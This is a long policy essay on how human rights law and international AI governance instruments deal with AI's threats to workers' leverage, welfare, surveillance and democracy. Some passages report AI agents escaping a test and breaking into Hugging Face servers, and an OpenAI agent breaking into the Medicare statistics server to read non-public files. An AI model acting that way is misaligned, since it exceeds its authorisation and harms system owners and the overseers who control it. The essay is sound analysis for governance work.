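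In a case the committee decided in 1991, leaders of the Mikmaq, an Indigenous people in Canada, complained that the government had not invited them to constitutional conferences on Indigenous rights. The committee found no violation. It reasoned that laws often affect large groups, and that Article 25 doesn't give each group an unconditional right to choose how it takes part. If people could not insist on attending conferences about their own rights, citizens without jobs could hardly insist that ministers follow their advice. The government could take less notice of them every year while they kept their legal rights to vote and protest.

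Voters' best legal argument might come from another part of the general comment, which says that elected representatives must "in fact exercise governmental power". If ministers signed whatever an AI system recommended and could no longer judge or overrule it, voters could argue that they had elected people who did not govern. The committee would have to decide how this differed from relying on a central bank or expert advisers, as governments already do. One reasonable test would be whether parliament could still change the system's instructions and find out what it had done.

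The same general comment says that voters should form their opinions free from "manipulative interference of any kind", but it does not define manipulation. Using a chatbot that invents facts to win an argument might count as manipulation, while using one that just argues well probably would not. The committee accepts reasonable limits on campaign spending where heavy spending would distort the democratic process. Governments could use the same reasoning to limit how much AI a campaign may use, although they would also have to respect free speech.

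Oman provides for its people but gives them little say in government. In 2020 it joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, but not the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. If AI made most workers unnecessary, other governments might find a similar combination attractive, since benefits would cost them only money.

### Why companies are bound mainly through states

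Companies cannot join the covenants, and victims cannot bring an international complaint against a company under them. A worker whose employer reads her private messages must sue under national law or argue that the state failed to protect her. Governments have generally preferred this arrangement because it leaves them in charge of regulating business. In 2004 they shelved a UN proposal to give companies direct human rights duties.

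The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, partly fill this gap. They restate the duty of states to protect people from companies, say that companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights, and call for better remedies for victims. A company should meet this responsibility everywhere it operates, even where national law requires less.

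Under the principles, companies should carry out due diligence. A company that sells AI to a welfare ministry, for example, should first assess whom its system could harm, preferably by talking to claimants. It should then change the system to prevent those harms, check whether the changes worked and report publicly on the results. If the company has helped to cause harm, it should help to put that right. It should also use its influence over customers who misuse its products and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship.

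The principles are not legally binding, but legislators can turn them into law. France did so for its largest companies in 2017, and in 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its due diligence plan after a union sued. Such laws would still do little about the loss of leverage, because each company assesses only its own effects. If 1,000 companies lawfully replaced half their staff, each could reasonably conclude that it had violated nobody's rights, yet together they might have removed most people's bargaining power.

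Alston described the technology sector as "a virtually human rights-free zone". He exaggerated slightly, since many countries already applied privacy and discrimination laws to technology companies. He also dismissed most of the industry's voluntary ethics codes as vague and unenforceable. He was right that a company can't be trusted to write, interpret and enforce its own rules, and he concluded that governments should legally require these companies to respect human rights.

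Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made similar demands in an interview, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (Sharma, 2026). He wanted AI companies to follow the UN's business principles and to assess a system's effects on human rights when they design, release and market it. He compared AI to medicines, which companies must test before they sell them.

By September Türk was more alarmed. In *HRC 63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council, Türk (2026) said he shared the fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, links this fear partly to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Türk called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety, limits agreed between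 the countries that host AI and those that supply its parts, and independent verification. He also called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. If states obeyed it, the ban would remove one of the easiest routes to an AI-enabled coup.

In November he complained that the world still had no common rules to pace or steer AI development, according to The Straits Times. He said he had written to the leading companies to ask for safeguards, and wanted AI's benefits shared fairly. He also asked who decides what risks humanity takes, given discussion that AI could cause civilisation to collapse. Article 25 only partly answers that question about participation, because citizens can vote for their own government but not for the one that regulates a foreign AI company.

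Türk can't order governments or companies to do any of this. His September speech was also much more specific about safety than about leverage. On work and democracy, he said only that governments needed to consider AI's effects.

### Would enforcing the law be enough?

Many of the worst uses of AI, such as a government using it to collect debts without legal authority or to track peaceful protesters, are already unlawful in countries that have joined the covenants. Michael O'Flaherty, human rights commissioner of the 46-state Council of Europe, takes a similar view of Europe. In the Council's *The human line* (2025), he calls the current framework "robust" and says that the immediate challenge is to implement it.

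His framework includes a newer European treaty on AI and the EU's AI Act as well as the covenants. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Council of Europe expert committee concluded in 2020 that existing rules were inadequate for AI and that a new legal framework was needed. His position and the committee's are compatible if the newer rules filled the gaps.

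A more fundamental objection is that human rights law works only in states that need their people. On paper, however, the duty to uphold human rights applies to all states "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems", according to a declaration quoted in the United Nations' *The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. People with very little leverage have also won cases. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee ruled that Tasmania's ban on gay sex violated the privacy of Nicholas Toonen, a local campaigner. Australia's parliament passed a law that year to override the ban, and Tasmania repealed it in 1997.

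But the committee relied on Australians to act on its ruling, because it has no power to enforce its decisions. It has 18 part-time members and can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted the procedure. The civil covenant also lets states complain about one another, but none ever has. Türk warned in September that lack of money was endangering the work of the UN's treaty committees.

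Enforcement therefore depends mostly on people inside each country. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties improved governments' behaviour mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People there had reason to demand their rights and some chance of getting them, and the treaties helped them sue and campaign. If AI made protests and strikes easier to ignore, the treaties would probably have less effect.

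A group that wins in court can still gain little if it lacks leverage, even in a stable democracy with independent courts. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners was unlawful. Politicians of both main parties refused to lift it, and in 2017 the government settled the matter with a change that let perhaps 100 more prisoners vote at a time. Prisoners are unusually unpopular, so voters who had lost their jobs would surely do better if they were a majority, at least while elections still determined who governed.

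Better enforcement would solve most of the legal problems in the welfare example, because the law already defines what claimants are owed. It would do less for people who had lost their work, since a government could obey both covenants and still largely ignore these people. The Human Rights Committee could narrow this gap without a new treaty by issuing a new general comment on Article 25. The Committee could state, for example, that elected representatives must be able to understand, overrule and replace any AI system that governs on their behalf. Governments could ignore the comment, but voters and national courts could use it as a standard against them.

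## Which international rules and bodies exist, and what do they leave uncovered?

Governments agreed the two covenants half a century before anyone built an AI agent. They have since added several instruments written for AI, but only two create legal duties. One is a European treaty that has not yet taken effect, and the other is an EU law whose main duties for welfare, hiring and policing do not start until December 2027. The others are reports, talks and promises. How well any of them protects people depends on whom it binds, what it covers, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

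### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, after negotiations that included the United States, Japan and nine other non-member countries. It is the first binding treaty on AI and human rights.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. They included the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Signing shows that a government intends to join, but only ratification binds it, and only the EU had ratified, in May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect more than three months later, the Council explains. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications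 must come from member states. Even if all four had arrived on 24 October, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

Once the convention is in force, governments that have ratified it must apply it to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. People must be able to learn enough about a system to contest its decisions, and must have somewhere to complain. Governments must also assess the risks of AI and consider whether to ban some uses. Unusually, the convention covers democracy as well as individual rights. Governments must try to stop anyone using AI to undermine democratic institutions and to protect people's ability to join public debate and form their own opinions.

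The convention covers other companies only indirectly. Each state must address the risks they create, but it can choose between applying the treaty's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. A Norwegian bank and a Ukrainian bank could therefore use the same software to refuse loans and face different rules. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that negotiators had weakened protection, partly by giving states this choice. The drafting group met in private, so outsiders can't easily tell which governments pushed for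 the change.

States also have a lot of freedom in how they carry out their duties. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that they may rely on existing laws or even non-binding guidance. It adds that the convention creates no new human rights. Stoyanova argues that general wording need not make obligations weak. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the rights it enforces, so the convention's principles could influence its judgments. Lawyers for a protester tracked by face recognition could cite the convention, although the protester could not sue under it.

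The largest exemption concerns security. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes such exemptions as usual when a treaty has to satisfy many countries, and a treaty without them would probably have attracted few signatures. But the drafters listed some states' repressive use of AI among the dangers they had in mind, and governments commonly justify repression on national security grounds.

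Compliance depends largely on the states themselves. Each must set up an independent national body to oversee its compliance, and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. If one state thinks another has broken the rules, the two must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no court of its own and imposes no fines.

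### HUDERIA

The convention requires governments to assess risks but does not prescribe a method. In November 2024 the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted an optional method, HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment).

Suppose a city wants AI to decide who gets public housing. Under HUDERIA, the city would first examine what the system is for, how it works and where it will be used, to decide whether the risks justify a full assessment. It would then identify the people the system could affect, such as tenants and homeless families, and ask for their views. It would judge each possible harm by how serious and likely it is, how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone. Wrongly refusing a homeless family might be rare, but it would matter more than a common error that a clerk could easily correct. The city would then plan how to prevent the harms,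 or at least reduce them and compensate the victims. It would repeat the process whenever the system or its use changed.

This is a sensible way to find problems early, and officials who had consulted benefit claimants might well have noticed that many had irregular incomes. But the institution that wants the system will often do the assessment itself, and it can be tempted to find the risks acceptable. HUDERIA also assesses one system at a time so, like company due diligence, it would miss the combined effect of many departments replacing their officials.

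### The EU AI Act as it now applies

The AI Act applies to companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU, including foreign companies whose systems produce results that people use there. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" uses and leaves most other AI unregulated.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or a suspect in a serious crime. They could not use it to find a lone protester accused of a minor offence. The Act classes face recognition on recorded footage as high-risk and permits it under conditions.

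Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had duties under EU law since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models must test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents to the European Commission, which gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Since that month, companies have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. A campaign in the EU therefore could not lawfully use AI persuaders that concealed they were AI, like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

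High-risk uses include deciding benefit claims, screening job applicants and trying to influence how people vote. Suppliers of these systems will have to control risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. On 14 October the EU recognised the first official technical standard under the Act, which sets out how suppliers can manage quality, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Suppliers don't have to use the standard, but regulators will presume that any supplier following it meets the Act's requirements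 on quality management.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national regulators supervise most other systems. Suppliers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance before putting them on the market. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. But each EU country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so a welfare ministry might escape a fine for a breach that would cost a bank millions.

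The Act might not apply to another scheme like Robodebt, because it covers software that reclaims benefits only if the software counts as AI. The Act and the Framework Convention use closely matching definitions of AI, which the Council of Europe says exclude simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. Robodebt used a simple rule of this kind, dividing a yearly income by 26. Advanced AI would clearly fall within both definitions, but a government could still do serious harm with simpler software that they don't cover.

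### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that any member state can use, whether or not it has AI companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss how to respond. The General Assembly restricted both to non-military matters.

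The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged governments not to wait, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can oblige them to act. The Dialogue's chairs summarise the discussion instead of negotiating a treaty, so the Geneva meeting produced no rules. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first full report that year.

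The Dialogue may matter most to countries that have had no part in earlier talks. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It also says that most governments in rich countries lack the technical staff to keep up. Joining the talks in Geneva helps with the first problem, but a country that can't test a model itself still has to rely on what the model's developer discloses.

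### What the panel says about rights and democracy

The panel concludes that AI creates opportunities and structural risks for human rights, public information and democracy. Although its mandate is to avoid prescribing policy, its main recommendation in this area is that regulators focus less on individual pieces of content and more on how companies design systems that target and persuade people.

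The evidence on persuasion supports this fairly well. In research the panel cites, extra training increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. A developer's choices can therefore make the same basic model much more or less persuasive. But researchers could also train small open models to persuade as well as the leading ones, so rules for a few large companies would not be enough. The panel also reports a laboratory experiment in which one model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, though this does not show that a campaign could move an electorate that far.

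A study of 37 countries found that language models rate governments more favourably where the state controls the media more tightly. The panel thinks state media may be shaping the text that models learn from. If so, a government could influence what chatbots tell people abroad by publishing large amounts of text, without approaching an AI company.

The panel is less convincing on how AI affects whole societies. It describes three dangers: people may gradually lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood, politicians may dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, and AI may create a false appearance of public agreement. It says that together these undermine the shared reality on which democracy depends. Yet its list of evidence gaps includes how individual encounters with AI lead to such outcomes or affect civic participation. The panel should therefore have presented its claim about democracy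 as a plausible hypothesis.

The panel is similarly inconsistent about elections. It says in one place that there are documented cases of AI-generated deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but its more detailed discussion says that experts disagree about such cases. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, but that count does not show how many votes the deepfakes changed. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, but the panel notes that the ruling is still in dispute and that one of the contested issues is whether a social media platform promoted a candidate, which is different from a deepfake.

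The panel says its members broadly agree with the report, though not necessarily with every point. Unlike the UN's climate panel, which gives a level of confidence for its main conclusions, it doesn't give one for each finding on democracy, so a minister can't easily tell well-established results from worries. The panel does acknowledge that it can't yet say how AI will affect employment overall and that it has little evidence on whether existing rules work, although it counted more than 40 types of governance instrument. In discussing concentrated power, it comes closest to addressing people's loss of leverage when it warns that governments that rely on taxing labour could run short of money.

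### The White House accord and the US–China talks

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. It covers how companies manage dangerous systems but does not limit what the government or the companies' customers may do with AI.

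The US government has since made further requests, which are also voluntary. On 9 October, Axios reported that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. A week later, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's newsletter, three federal agencies published ten practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions without being told to.

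Companies that break their promises might still face legal consequences, because US states can sue companies that deceive consumers. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. No court has ruled on them yet. Penalties can be very large. A week after the filings, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in an unrelated case about deceptive statements, though Meta says it will appeal. A company that announced an independent audit and then skipped it might face a similar claim. But consumer law mainly punishes false statements, so a company could protect itself by promising less.

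The talks with China are even less developed. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China–US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. These talks matter because the two countries hold most of the world's known AI computing power, and a quick warning could prevent an accident from becoming a military crisis. The talks do not protect citizens of either country. Neither government is likely to use them to question how the other watches its own people, because doing so would invite the same questions about itself.

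### Security agencies and lawful automation

A domestic intelligence agency that used AI to map a protest movement would probably not break any rule written specifically for AI. The Framework Convention lets states exempt such work, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police who used the same system to investigate ordinary crimes would have to follow the Act.

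Human rights law still applies, but courts usually examine surveillance only after somebody discovers it and sues. Nikolay Glukhin could challenge the surveillance used against him because the police arrested him, while the organisers of a movement that an agency quietly disrupted might never know they had a case. Duties to test, document and assess a system in advance would help most when victims can't see what is happening, but governments have exempted themselves from these duties in those cases.

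Military AI has the same gap, since no instrument described here would stop a president from ordering drones that obey him personally. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a separate UN weapons treaty for over a decade, but they had still not agreed on a ban when Volker Türk called for one in September.

People can also lose influence through lawful automation, which is a different kind of gap because nobody has to claim an exemption. The Council of Europe says its convention does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI. The AI Act will require employers to tell workers about high-risk systems, but it lets employers replace those workers. A separate EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies, but the dismissals can go ahead afterwards. That law doesn't apply if a company simply stops hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues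 think this is how employment of young Americans has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Part of this gap is deliberate and reasonable, since few people would want a treaty that stopped a tax office from automating its filing. The Framework Convention may offer one way to close some of the rest, because it requires states to protect the "effectiveness" of democratic institutions. Its conference of parties could decide that a parliament is no longer effective if it cannot overrule the AI its ministers rely on. That would help voters keep control of decisions, but it would not restore workers' power to strike.

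The table compares the two binding AI instruments. The covenants also apply to these threats, as far as their wording and enforcement allow. The UN bodies, the accord and the US–China talks add no binding rules for any row.

| Threat | Framework Convention, once in force | EU AI Act | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies replace staff with AI agents | No express rules on the economic side of AI | Employers must tell workers about high-risk systems from December 2027 | Workers' loss of bargaining power |
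| AI decides benefit claims | People must be able to contest decisions and complain | Risk controls and human oversight from December 2027 | Harm done by simple software that does not count as AI |
| Police and employers watch organisers | Applies to police; each state decides how to deal with employers | Bans most live face recognition by police, and most emotion recognition at work | Surveillance for national security |
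| AI floods consultations or sways voters | States must try to protect public debate and free opinion | Chatbots must identify themselves; bans manipulation that causes significant harm | Persuasion by an openly artificial but very effective chatbot |
| A few people use AI to seize power | States must try to protect democratic institutions, but defence is exempt | Excludes military systems | Armed forces whose AI obeys one person |
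| Ministers leave decisions to AI | Might require parliaments to keep effective control | Human oversight of high-risk systems only | Gradual, lawful delegation of policy |
| Most people lose their wages | No duty to replace lost income | No duty to replace lost income | How countries tax and share the profits from AI |

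## What would international governance have to be able to do?

The gaps in existing law suggest that international governance would need minimum rules that bind governments as well as companies, and a way to check that both obey them. Breaking the rules, or staying outside them, would have to put a state or company at a disadvantage. People harmed by foreign companies or governments would need a remedy, and countries without AI companies would need a share of the income from AI. Governments would also have to revise the rules about as fast as the technology changes, and may have to adopt them while ordinary people still have the leverage to demand them.

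### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on Medicare's statistics server, and it read files that were not public.

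OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it, the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia noticed the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September, but the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until 19 September. The public found out on 24 September.

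OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. But OpenAI executive Jason Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

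This was a fairly easy case because the harm was small, the company eventually admitted it, and Australia is rich enough to investigate. International rules would also have to work in a poor country whose government is misusing AI and does not intend to disclose it.

### Rules that bind governments too

Rules that bind only companies would miss some of the worst dangers, such as a president who wants drones that obey only him or a police chief who wants to find protest organisers. Yet governments tend to exempt themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions it studied. Governments often don't publish whatever rules cover these exempt uses, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist.

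The minimum set of international rules could be short. No single person should be able to command enough autonomous weapons to seize power, and AI surveillance of individuals should need approval from an independent judge. Anyone should be able to challenge an automated decision before an independent tribunal, and parliaments should be able to overrule and replace any AI that ministers rely on. These rules would still allow a tax office to automate its filing. Many countries need to adopt them so that no government bears the burden alone.

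Governments have previously accepted outside checks on how they treat their own people. More than 90 have joined a UN treaty against torture that lets international inspectors visit prisons and police cells and talk to detainees in private. But the United States, China and Russia have not joined. In October 2022 the inspectors suspended a visit to Australia because two of its states had kept them out of some sites, and they later cancelled it. Australia faced almost no consequences. Intelligence agencies would probably resist AI inspectors much harder than those states resisted prison inspectors.

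### What inspectors could see, and what they would miss

Large things that are hard to move are the easiest to inspect. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use enough electricity to show up in power companies' records. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases much of its proposal on this. National regulators would license the companies that train the most powerful models, the models themselves, and large data centres. Data centres would have to account for the chips they buy and turn away unlicensed customers. Regulators would also check that a company had used the hardware it had declared.

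As examples, they suggest licensing models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. If each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and the company uses 40% of that, 1,000 chips could train such a model in about two weeks:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 million seconds

A data centre with 900 chips would not need a licence and could finish in 16 days. Trager and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and suggest that regulators could measure a data centre's total computing capacity instead of counting chips.

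*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of possible checks. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could review each country's laws and enforcement, or inspectors could visit large data centres, as they visit nuclear plants. Ho and colleagues warn that governments will find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks, partly because they fear inspectors will leak secrets.

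The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent because it covers both armies and private factories. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, which amounted to thousands of tonnes. But the inspectors had no way to find a small undeclared amount. In 2018, a year after they confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared weapons, somebody used a nerve agent of Soviet design to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian government.

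Audits of models come somewhere in between. An auditor with enough access can test a model for dangerous abilities and read the developer's safety records. She can also take a digital fingerprint of the model and use it later to check whether a company is running the version she tested. But any further training changes the fingerprint, and the audit can't reveal what customers do with the model.

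It would be hardest to see how an agency uses a finished model against its own citizens. Suppose an intelligence agency wants to read everything that 10,000 activists write, and each sends 200 messages a day of about 50 tokens. That makes 100 million tokens a day. A freely available model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, needs about 140 billion operations to read one token. A single chip could therefore do the day's reading in about five hours:

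10⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 17,500 seconds

No licensing rule for data centres would catch this, and an inspector looking at the chip from outside couldn't tell it apart from one translating hospital leaflets.

Inspectors would have to rely on contracts, court approvals, activity logs and people willing to talk. The officials behind Australia's Robodebt scheme misled their own country's Ombudsman, so foreign inspectors should expect to be misled too. Logs would be more reliable if a court or another independent body held them. Staff who are willing to talk may matter even more than logs, but an agency that replaces its officials with AI will have fewer of them.

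### Consequences for breaking the rules or staying outside

Trager and colleagues propose enforcing the rules through trade. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell them chips. Governments usually prefer to leave punishing a rule-breaker to others, so they suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that failed to impose them would then risk its own access to the market.

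The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already does something similar without a treaty. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list". Economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. South Africa went on the list in February 2023 and came off in October 2025 after improving its enforcement.

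But the list works much less well against the strongest countries. In 2016 the task force's own evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, yet the task force never put it on the list. The problem is worse for AI, because most of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States. A small country that banned American AI would hurt itself far more than it hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left the strict version of their system, others might follow and the system might collapse.

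Trade bans can also harm the people they are supposed to help. Under a broad ban, patients in a dictatorship would lose useful medical AI because their rulers misused surveillance software. Restrictions limited to surveillance tools, weapons and the largest chip orders would do less harm, but governments could evade them more easily.

### Remedies across borders

Punishing a country does not help the people AI has harmed. If the agent in the Medicare portal had copied patients' records, a patient in Perth would have needed someone to tell her about it, proof of which company was responsible, and a court that could make an American company pay.

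A treaty could give people harmed by AI agents rights similar to those of airline passengers. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, someone injured in an accident on an international flight can usually sue in the country where she lives, if the airline does business there. She does not have to prove fault for damages up to roughly $200,000. AI developers could insure against the claims they would face, as airlines do.

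Someone harmed by an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that would link agents' actions to known people, and acknowledges that the registry would eventually need international coordination. It would help most with agents that make contracts or handle complaints, and less with agents that break into servers, since those are unlikely to identify themselves.

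Regulators in different countries would also have to work together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index, assesses whether countries can investigate jointly, accept one another's certificates and act against foreign AI providers. But one of its indicators is whether a country has signed a cooperation agreement, and a country can sign one without its regulators ever using it.

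Victims of foreign governments have an even harder time, because courts rarely let people sue another state. In one exception, an English judge in 2022 allowed Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident living in London, to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. A treaty could extend this exception to AI surveillance, though governments that spy on exiles would have good reason not to sign it.

### A share of AI income

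Countries that buy their AI from abroad could lose much of their tax revenue just as more people need support. Most proposals would give these countries access to AI rather than income from it. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body proposed a global fund that would collect donations and spend them mainly in countries with few resources for AI, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. Donors can stop giving at any time, so such a fund can't replace lost taxes.

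A levy would be more dependable. In 2006 France introduced a charge on air tickets and used the money to help Unitaid, an international health agency, get medicines to poorer countries. Several other governments copied it. The amounts were small, but the charge shows that governments can tax a global industry to benefit people abroad.

The sums would need to be much larger for AI. If AI companies earned profits of $2 trillion a year and paid a tenth into an international fund for six billion people, the fund would receive $200 billion a year, nearly as much as rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. That would pay for a lot of clinics and schools, but it is only about $33 per person a year, which would not replace anybody's wage. A token tax collected where customers live would need less international agreement, but would raise little where people buy little AI.

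The host countries would have to give up revenue, and their voters might object, especially if they were losing jobs. Sharing the money could also recreate the problem of the oil states, since an autocrat who received $33 for each citizen could spend it on more police. Paying people directly through their phones or bank accounts would reduce this danger, although the autocrat would still control the phone networks and banks.

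### Keeping the rules up to date

Technical limits go out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. If better training methods accounted for the whole fall, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations in 2026 would need only 10²² in 2030, and a treaty that set its limit at 10²⁴ and took four years to amend would no longer cover it. Cheaper chips account for part of the fall, so the number of operations would drop more slowly, but the limit would still become too high.

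*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends basing certificates on lasting requirements for how organisations govern AI, and adjusting the technical requirements as AI changes. This approach suits human rights rules well. A requirement that a tribunal can overturn automated decisions makes sense whatever software makes them, so negotiators could put it in the treaty itself and leave numerical requirements to an annex that is easier to amend.

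The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a fast procedure for tightening its limits. If members can't reach consensus, a large enough majority can bind all of them, and no parliament has to ratify the treaty again. In 1987 members agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, which damage ozone, and by 1992 they had decided to end production in rich countries from 1996. But the protocol dealt with a few chemicals that industry was learning to replace. Governments will be more reluctant to let a majority decide how much AI they can build. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of countries may have to act first on urgent risks, while broader groups work on long-term agreement.

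### How the proposals compare

Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. A commission would assess the evidence, much as the UN's new scientific panel does. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance. A public-private partnership would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a research project would work on making AI safer. Ho and colleagues don't claim to have found the best arrangement. They also doubt that access alone would do much for countries that lack electricity, training and local businesses to use it.

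Trager and colleagues offer a more complete system of enforcement. Both papers have authors who worked for AI companies, which may have made them more realistic about trade secrets and perhaps gentler on the industry. To keep secrets from spreading, Trager and colleagues would have each government inspect its own companies while the international body checks whether the government does this properly. This is sensible for companies, but it leaves a government in charge of inspecting itself. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They argue that the most serious risks will appear first in private companies and that agreement on military AI will take longer. Both may be true, but the exclusion leaves out military and intelligence AI, the two uses that matter most for a coup.

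In 2025 a panel convened by a council of former UN General Assembly presidents made broader recommendations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly another name for advanced AI. The panel called for a special session of the General Assembly, an early-warning observatory, a system for certifying safe AGI, a UN convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency, according to its chair, Jerome Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) adds that the convention and agency should ensure that countries share the benefits fairly.

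Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements* quotes the panel's warning that concentrated control of AGI could cause "widespread disempowerment" and undermine democratic institutions. But the panel's proposed certificates would mainly confirm that a system is secure, honest and under human control. A system that secret police used to find dissidents could pass all these tests, and being well controlled would make it more useful to them.

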